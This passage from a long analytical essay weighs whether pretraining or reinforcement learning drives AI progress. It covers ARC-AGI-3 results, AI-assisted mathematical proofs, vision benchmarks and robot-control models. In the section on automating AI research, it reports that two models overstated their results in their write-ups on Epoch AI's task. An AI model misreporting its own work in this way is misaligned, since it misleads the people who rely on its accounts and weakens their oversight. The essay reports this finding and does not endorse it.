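Prediction alone might still have reached the same level later. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o with a loss that was 0.028 lower. If each further reduction of this size brought another 10 points, a model without reasoning training would match o3 at a loss of about

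0.904 − (22 / 10) × 0.028 = 0.84

OpenAI has since gone well below that. But extrapolating from two models is little more than guessing, and the later models have all had reinforcement learning too, so their scores don't show what they could do without it.

The broad thesis fits the data much better, because it predicts progress from both pretraining and the stages added to it. Ivanov's results also support the idea that pretraining is the core. His formula explains 90% of the variation in the models' scores, and about half of the progress he measured came with lower loss. So a base model's skill at prediction still matters after extensive post-training.

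Silver and Sutton can argue that models improved most in 2024 and 2025 through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from the results of their own attempts, and that the share of learning that comes from experience should keep growing. If so, Pachocki's description of such methods as ways of harnessing what pretraining produced would be misleading. Who is right depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use those it already has.

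### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers try to answer this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including a success. In a sense, the model could already solve the problem, and reinforcement learning only had to make the solution more likely.

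*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones.

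Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It would solve about 10 of them with one attempt at each, and nearly all of them with 100 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it might solve 70 of the problems every time and the other 30 never.

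One weakness of this method is that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American AIME competition, one of the tests Yue's team used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The team therefore read some of the successful solutions and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

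*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, also found evidence that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewards based on correct answers. The training evidently strengthened habits the model already had, such as working through problems in computer code. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the result reflects Qwen's pretraining more than reinforcement learning in general. Other researchers later found signs that Qwen models had memorized some of the test problems.

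The best evidence on the other side comes from longer training on more varied tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already strong, training did much less to extend the range of problems it could solve, which is closer to what Yue's team found.

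Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested more directly whether a model can learn a new skill. They invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have read about them. They taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two. The model learned to combine more than two, and the skill carried over to a different kind of task. Next-token training on the same material did not have this effect. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something that predicting the same examples does not, although the new skill was a way of combining operations the model already knew.

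Combining known steps could account for a lot of progress. Suppose a problem requires four steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 50%, it will solve the hard problem about once in 16 attempts, often enough to start learning from it directly. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the base model would eventually have produced the same solution given enough attempts.

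In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found conditions under which each side is right. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve, even with 128 attempts allowed, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. The models could transfer their reasoning to an unfamiliar kind of setting only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of it.

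These results support a stronger role for reinforcement learning than "harnessing" suggests, because practice can build skills that prediction did not produce. They also support starting with pretraining, since practice worked only when the model already had something to combine. But every model in these experiments had first learned by prediction, so the experiments do not test Silver's claim that a system could build such a foundation through its own experience.

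## Whether text-trained systems can learn what their text did not contain

Some tasks require knowledge that training never supplied, so combining known steps is not enough. People often face such tasks when they learn a new game in minutes or a new job over months, and a few discover things nobody knew before. Critics of language models doubt that a system can do the same if it needs enormous amounts of data, stops learning when training ends and starts out by imitating people.

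### How much experience people and models need

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organizers of BabyLM, a competition in training language models on small amounts of text. LeCun estimates in IT之家 that a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is at least 150,000 times as many words.

Entrants in the BabyLM competition may train a language model on at most 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech, film subtitles and children's stories. Alex Warstadt and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly measured knowledge of language, such as whether a model recognizes that "the dogs near the gate bark" is correct and "the dogs near the gate barks" is not. So a model can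 learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and training on trillions more mainly helps it learn facts and rarer skills.

The small models had an advantage over children, though, because they could go over the same text many times. In the 2024 competition, entries that used more computing power tended to score higher, and for 2025 the organizers limited each model to ten passes over its text.

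Many of the competition's 2023 entrants arranged their training text from simple to complex, roughly as a child might encounter it, and most gained little. In 2024, no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organizers' baseline models. These results are weak evidence against the idea that models would learn much faster if their training were more like a childhood. But captioned pictures are a poor substitute for handling objects, and the models were very small.

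The gap is just as wide in driving. Transformer's reporter needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a Florida licence, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles:

200,000,000 / 1,500 ≈ 133,000

This overstates how much practice Waymo needed, because most of those miles came after its cars could already drive. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, roughly 13,000 times the learner's distance. Waymo's system is also not a language model, so the comparison is better evidence about neural networks in general than about learning from text.

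A common reply is that the learner driver has had far more than 50 hours of training. The driver has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving, preceded by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, if that counts as training. This explains the gap in driving better than the gap in words, since language evolved much more recently than eyesight.

For practical purposes, it is more useful to compare a pretrained model with an adult, after each has had its head start. Researchers can present both with something new and count how much experience each needs to learn it.

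### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 as a successor to Chollet's earlier puzzles, uses small video games to make this comparison. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things and watch what happens.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The baseline was originally the second-best human player, but one lucky early choice could make that standard unfair, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, based on tests with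 about 500 members of the public.

The best score was 0.51% in March. It reached 7.78% in early July and 30.16% later that month, with Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. The table gives the latest scores for leading models, from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | With ARC Prize's standard software | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
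| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. The baseline slightly overstates human efficiency because it leaves out everyone who gave up on a level.

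The two columns of the table differ mainly in what the model retains. The standard software keeps only the notes the model writes, while the alternative also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one public game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

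Other teams got similar results by changing the software around a model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This brought Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to about 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

Astra also writes such programs when it has the tools. In a maze game with guards, ARC Prize watched it write programs first for finding routes, then for combat, and then for guards on patrol. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is a world model in the sense LeCun cares about, since it predicts the results of actions, although Astra wrote it as code instead of learning it from video.

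These results are strong evidence that a system trained largely on text does not always need far more experience than a person to learn something new. They do not extend to everything people learn, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Developers have also had the public games since March and could have trained their models on similar ones, which may explain part of the jump between July and September.

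Skill at puzzles does not guarantee the ability either. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on the first ARC benchmark, where the player sees a few worked examples, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why a released model stops learning

Astra learned the games without any change to its weights. Everything it learned was in its notes, its programs and the text it was processing, so a new copy of Astra without these would have to start again.

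Developers keep the weights fixed partly because changing them can damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. During pretraining, the variety of the text limits the damage, but if a developer later trains the model only on one company's documents, nothing protects the rest of its knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by ordinary training, and its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%.

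Developers also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. They test a model before releasing it, and a model that changed every day would need testing every day. One set of weights can serve millions of people, while a separate set for each person would be expensive to store and run. If everyone's conversations changed one shared set, private information could leak from one user to another, and malicious users could train the model to behave badly.

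The simplest substitute is a longer prompt, but it uses a lot of memory. Patel gave a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. An employee who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would take in 7.5 million words over 250 working days. That is about 10 million tokens, which would need 3.2 terabytes. Newer designs store each token more compactly, but keeping years of experience in a prompt is still impractical.

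An assistant can record in a memory file that a customer prefers short invoices and look this up next time. Notes work well for knowledge that can be put into words, but an experienced nurse who sees at a glance that a patient is getting worse may be unable to write down how they can tell. A note also helps only if the model identifies it as relevant.

The third option, retraining, does change the weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so retraining can give its models recent information every few months. But the models learn what is in the developer's data rather than what an individual user has explained to them over several months.

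Researchers have made some progress on updating weights without erasing what a model learned earlier. Lin and colleagues added a large bank of memory slots to a model and changed only those most specific to the new facts. The model learned just as much, and its score on the old questions fell by 11% instead of 89%. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. One copy of the model answers with a demonstration in its prompt, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without it. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

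Learning a few skills in sequence is still far from learning on the job for years, and Steve Byrnes doubts that the present approach can achieve that. A person's skill after a year of practice comes from a year of changes to the brain. To imitate that person, a model with fixed weights has to reproduce the effect of all those changes within its prompt, and he argues that imitation cannot teach it to do this.

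ARC-AGI-3 shows that prompts and notes can replace changes to the weights for the length of a game, which is longer than many people expected, but it does not test tasks that take months. Companies may also feel less pressure to make models learn over longer periods than the problem's importance suggests, because a company that replaces its models every few months gains little from teaching the old ones.

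### Does imitation set a ceiling?

Even a system that never stopped learning might be unable to go beyond what people know. Pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of human writers, including their mistakes. If most writers get a problem wrong, a perfect predictor will usually get it wrong too. Silver and Sutton made this limit a central argument for learning from experience.

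The argument is right about the training target, but a model can outperform the people it imitates. Suppose each of many chess players finds the best move in a position 40% of the time, and the rest of their choices are spread over a dozen other moves. A model that reproduces these proportions also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always chooses its most probable move, it finds the best one every time. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. A player with that advantage can expect to score about 95% of the points. The effect disappeared when they trained on players rated up to 1500, whose mistakes presumably had more in common.

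Choosing the most common answer cannot help when most people are wrong or nobody has an answer. Yuan Cao's objection is about these cases. He told Transformer that the human mind keeps revising a network of concepts, which may be how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A trained language model can recombine what it has stored, but he thinks its fixed weights prevent it from producing truly new ideas.

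Cao's company has offered little evidence that adding symbolic reasoning solves the problem. Its platform suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task, it suggested a similar design, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind raises a related objection in a paper that, according to IT之家's summary, argues that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack the creative leap. He wants AI systems to develop physical intuition by running simulations with a body in a virtual environment before they derive formulas or write code. Einstein's realization that a person in free fall feels no weight, for example, seems to depend on imagining a situation rather than manipulating sentences about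 it.

Reinforcement learning with a proof checker gives a model another way to exceed the limits of its training text. It is unclear how far this method can take a model that began by imitating text, but two such models made substantial progress with it in the autumn of 2026.

### The Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude.

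He published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and checking them with Lean and a second, independently written checker, neither of which found an error. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, which passed six checkers.

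The work took about six weeks. Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which had proved a similar statement for simpler objects by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. These repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate them with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work towards a promising approach, but he has said that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

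People played a smaller visible part in the other result. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ steps by the usual method, so doubling n means 8 times as much work. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 7 times as much. Later improvements lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and a long-standing conjecture put the true limit at 2, where doubling n would mean 4 times as much work.

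In October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, which means that doubling the width of the matrices takes about 4.8 times as much work. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an unnamed internal model produced the method and that Rafael Pass soon published an independent proof. By the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had explained the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method can have a lower exponent, so the true limit is not 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the paper came with a partial machine-checked proof.

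A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2. The imitation ceiling, taken literally, therefore does not hold for models like these. It could still hold for models trained only on next-token prediction. Little is public about how OpenAI trained its model, how much computing power the search used, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. We cannot tell how much pretraining contributed to either proof.

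Nobody had previously combined Stepanov's method and theta lifts in this way. Cao could reply that both were in the literature, so both models only recombined what they had read. But a good deal of human mathematics also connects existing ideas, and if recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a system limited to recombination is not very limited.

The objection is easier to defend when it is about choosing questions and forming concepts. People had stated both problems precisely long before any model worked on them. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the year's results as evidence that AI can work through open problems once someone has formalized them. ARC Prize's next benchmark, due in early 2027, will test for an "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas and not just apply known ones.

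One result from the matrix paper is hard to count for either side, because the model found it unprompted but people recognized its value. On the way to its main result, the model proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes a number of steps that grows faster than the length of the list. For problems of this kind, earlier proofs had shown only that the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the length. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, writes that nobody had asked the model for this proof, and that two outside mathematicians pointed out its importance after publication.

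### AI research is harder to automate

Models have done much worse at inventing methods for training AI. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

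In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis et al. gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

According to OpenAI, one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem that had been open for decades. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any single link is removed, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Yet the same model recovered less than a sixth of a known improvement in AI research, so being weaker than the models behind the November proofs probably doesn't explain the result.

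### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

A computer can test a proof at little cost, while testing a training method means training a model. Suppose a model's ideas work once in 1,000 attempts. With a checker that costs almost nothing, it can try 5,000 ideas, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

If each test costs $100 and the budget is $5,000, it can try only 50:

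1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

The two models are equally inventive in this example, and only the price of a test differs.

A computer can also check the parts of a proof separately. The original code for the Riemann proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, Maier reports. Each one that passes is permanently correct, so later steps can rely on it. Without Lean's checks, hardly anyone would have had reason to trust 17 million lines that no person could read. AI experiments seldom give results as definite as these checks do. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, two changes that each help may cancel out, and a small gain may be luck.

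Easy checking could also explain the results on ARC-AGI-3, since a game responds at once to every action. It also fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. Their agents managed the engineering, where a program either runs or fails, but the research as a whole did not satisfy experts.

The cost of experiments does not fully explain why the models fell short on Epoch AI's task. The task had a measurable result and the models had money for many experiments, which a better researcher would have chosen more wisely. The models also misjudged what they had found, and cheaper tests would not necessarily fix that. People invented the method despite facing the same costs.

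The comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. chose their tasks beforehand and reported every result, whereas the news mostly covers only the proofs that succeed. A model that solved one famous problem in fifty would look brilliant in the headlines but score poorly on a test with tasks chosen in advance. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the full list of problems their models had attempted, it would be much easier to tell how far the models' work in mathematics is ahead of their other research.

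## Strength in mathematics and weakness in perception and movement

People do mathematics and AI research mostly in writing, but they don't need writing to catch a falling cup. In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun, who both teach at New York University, disagreed about what this means for AI. Wilson argued that current systems are better than most people at most problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun argued that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat.

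Wilson and LeCun can both be right, because they define "general" differently. Wilson counts the kinds of written problem a system can solve, so a cat would score zero. LeCun means the ability to cope with the physical world, which a program without a body cannot attempt. The breadth definition by Hendrycks and colleagues lies in between, since it leaves out movement but gives vision 10 of its 100 points. LeCun doesn't think people are general either. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors ask whether humans are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept. So his complaint has to be that language models lack something basic, not just that they have gaps.

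If language models acquire abilities in roughly the reverse of evolution's order, they should acquire sight and movement last. They may be doing so now, or something about starting from text may prevent it.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

The best models are nearing the top scores on written tests. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. METR reported in November that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those tasks mostly involve software, so they don't depend on seeing or moving well.

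*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simple questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To qualify, a question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five earlier models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The team then wrote three variations on each question, for a total of 544 questions in 136 families.

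The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counts a family of questions as correct only if the model answers all four versions correctly on all four tries. On this measure, the average fell to 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

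If mistakes were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy would get a whole family right only

0.97^16 ≈ 61%

of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. The top five models also answered every question correctly at least once in four tries. They have the ability but don't use it reliably.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols, presumably because more thinking doesn't help a model that has misread the picture.

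The exam does not measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the team chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. It also holds models to a stricter standard than people, who sometimes miscount mugs too. A question counted as elementary if most people can answer it, but a model had to answer correctly in all 16 attempts.

### Seeing what a picture implies

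A larger gap appears when the answer isn't directly visible. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and only 6.6% without the photographs or clips.

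The team sorted more than 8,500 failures by cause. In 53%, the models misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or which way it was facing. In 41%, they failed to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Faulty logic explained only 5%, so the models failed mostly because they reasoned from the wrong facts.

Software that let models zoom in and re-examine the pictures helped, though the best score on a subset of the tasks was still only 59.3%. It reduced most kinds of visual mistake, except for mistaking objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in space, which happened 102 times without the software and 101 times with it. An animal that misjudged depth this often would have trouble jumping onto a wall, so people who think text is the wrong foundation would expect this kind of weakness.

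The size of the gap is less certain than it looks. Only 15% of the original questions passed three rounds of review, and reviewers dropped any they disagreed on, which must have raised the human score. Many of the authors work for Elorian, a start-up that develops visual AI. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%.

Results on other vision tests vary in how weak they show models to be. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models scored 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three tries was correct. *FlowBench* (2026) tests where things are in a scene after an imagined movement, for example which of two objects is closer. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% of these questions right and people got 87.2%, although Astra and the people answered different sets of questions.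 People often answered as if nothing had moved.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) estimated how errors would change if models and the number of visual tokens kept growing. For perception tasks, the estimated error fell almost to zero in 72% of cases and levelled off at 20% or more in another 20% of cases. For reasoning about pictures, the figures were 53% and 33%. These are extrapolations from existing benchmarks, but they don't suggest that perception in general has hit a limit.

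SimpleBench asks everyday questions in words, including questions about space and time, and nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers once wrote on its website that people outperformed every model, the best of which had scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed that sentence out. Models have therefore more or less caught up with people on common sense about the physical world when the scene is described in words.

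### How a language model becomes a robot controller

Answering questions about a kitchen is still much easier for AI systems than working in one. Most leading robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which start from a language model and learn movement last.

Developers first connect a language model to a network that processes images and train the two together on pictures and text from the web. The resulting vision-language model can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes two robot-control models built on vision-language models. Google's RT-2 started from one with 55 billion parameters, and π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, started from PaliGemma, which has 3 billion.

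Next, developers train the model on recordings of robots doing tasks, usually steered by a person using a remote control. Each example contains a camera image, an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the robot's movement. The model learns to produce that movement from the image and the instruction.

A language model produces tokens, so it needs a way to express movements. RT-2 represents them as tokens. Suppose a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, and developers divide this range into 200 one-millimetre intervals. A movement of 3 centimetres to the right becomes number 130, and the model learns to predict "130" just as it learned to predict words. π0 instead passes the model's activations to a second network, which outputs the movement directly. The robot carries out the movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

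With this training, the robot learns what operators did whether or not it worked, which is the usual drawback of imitation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another survey, describes newer systems that also learn from failed attempts, using labels for how good each attempt was.

### What the head start adds

Researchers can test whether pretraining helps with movement by training two copies of a network on the same robot data, one pretrained and the other starting from random weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLM4VLA*, in simulation, with a model of about 3 billion parameters. In Calvin, one of the tests they used, a robot arm has to complete up to five tasks in a row in a setting that looks different from those it trained in. In Simpler, another test, it has to pick up vegetables and a spoon and stack blocks. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*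 (2026) made a similar comparison on three benchmarks.

| Test | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Simpler | 16% | 48% |
| *Rethinking VLM Representation*, first benchmark | 67% | 92% |
| Second benchmark | 19% | 46% |
| Third benchmark | 20% | 50% |

These are large gains from data that mostly contain no robots, and they are evidence against the idea that starting from language brings a model no closer to controlling movement. But a vision-language model has learned from pictures as well as text, and neither study tested a model that had learned from text alone, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from text.

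Zhang and colleagues found some signs that sight was the weaker part. When they kept the image network fixed during robot training, the Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 2.86. Keeping the word representations fixed made almost no difference. The model's word representations already suited the task, while its image representations did not, so the result doesn't show that language was unimportant. Telling a carrot from a spoon is enough to answer a question about a picture, but a robot has to locate the carrot's edges exactly to pick it up.

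They confirmed this by first training another model to predict robot movements from real photographs. When the image network could change at this stage, success on Simpler rose from 27.6% to 45.7%, even though they then kept that network fixed for the rest of training. When only the language part could change, success stayed almost the same.

Better general models did not make better controllers either. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues converted, the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored highest on Simpler, while one with 31 billion did worse than most. With only 24 attempts at each of four tasks, small differences mean little. Extra training on spatial skills such as pointing at objects and judging distances improved those skills but left the robot controllers no better, and usually slightly worse. These results count against the idea that movement will follow automatically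 once models get better at answering questions about the physical world.

### Does it save robot data?

If a pretrained model does better with the same recordings, it should need fewer recordings to do equally well. This inference is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) claims that its models substantially reduce the data needed for new tasks. The company sells access to these models, which were trained on a great deal of robot data as well as data from the web.

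*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) separated the effects of the two kinds of pretraining by training two models to move chess pieces with a robot arm. One was π0.5, a successor to π0 that had already been trained on data from many robots. The other started from PaliGemma and had no earlier robot training. After training on 10,000 demonstrations, both succeeded 60% of the time. The study didn't test smaller sets of demonstrations, where earlier robot training could matter more.

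*StarVLA-α* (2026) also got competitive results by training a vision-language model directly on the task. Additional robot data helped when it closely matched the task, but sometimes made the model worse in unfamiliar settings. In *UniWAM* (2026), by contrast, pretraining on robot data raised average success in simulation from 46.2% to 67.5%. Adding questions about pictures to the robot data made little difference (67.1%). First-person video of people helped, and the picture questions improved results further only when combined with that video.

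There is good evidence that a vision-language model is a better starting point than random weights, but only weak evidence that more web data keeps helping after that.

Two experiments suggest that robot models can benefit from learning to connect instructions with movements before they receive images. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a stage in which the part of the model that produces movements learns from written instructions alone. Including images at this stage lowered success slightly, from 60.4% to 57.6%. *LA4VLA* (2026) also found that models did better if they had first learned to connect instructions with movements without images. Adding vision later, or alongside, improved them further. No animal learns to move this way, so nature's order doesn't seem to be the only one that works, at least for robots.

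### New objects and unfamiliar homes

A robot that has practised with only one mug in one kitchen isn't much use in other kitchens. Web data should help, since it shows far more kinds of mug than any laboratory has.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* summarizes how π0.5 performed when Physical Intelligence removed different kinds of data from its training. Web data helped mainly with objects that didn't appear in the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Recordings from other robots and other places were important for working in homes the robot had never entered. This is roughly what one would expect, since the web has pictures of almost every object but hardly any recordings of how to open a stiff drawer. The comparison may understate the value of web data, because π0.5 was built on PaliGemma, which had already learned from the web.

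Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, reported larger gains from recordings of people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes the company's test of a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own results, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

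Skills can also carry over between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although its training examples of folding all came from much smaller, hobby-grade robots. The model had already used the industrial arms for other tasks.

### General-purpose models take the lead

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now rank first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system with a dedicated robot architecture. Until recently, controlling a robot seemed certain to require a model built for the purpose.

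Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% over the next three months. Performance on tasks that require precision did not measurably improve for a year, then improved sharply.

This is the best evidence yet that perception and movement, the late part of the reversed sequence, are emerging in models whose developers mostly aimed at writing, mathematics and code. It also counts against the view that robots need a new foundation, since nobody rebuilt these models around perception and action. But both models also trained on images and video, and an index can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of their reasoning.

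Playground, which produces the index, also reports that robots are still slow, that the most capable systems cost the most to run, and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. This projection is based on only three months of fast progress.

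None of this settles LeCun's comparison with a cat. The benchmarks consist largely of chores and object handling, which cats are very bad at, and they don't test whether a machine could chase a mouse through an unfamiliar garden. LeCun's claim is probably still true of the things cats do well.

### Why physical skill lags behind

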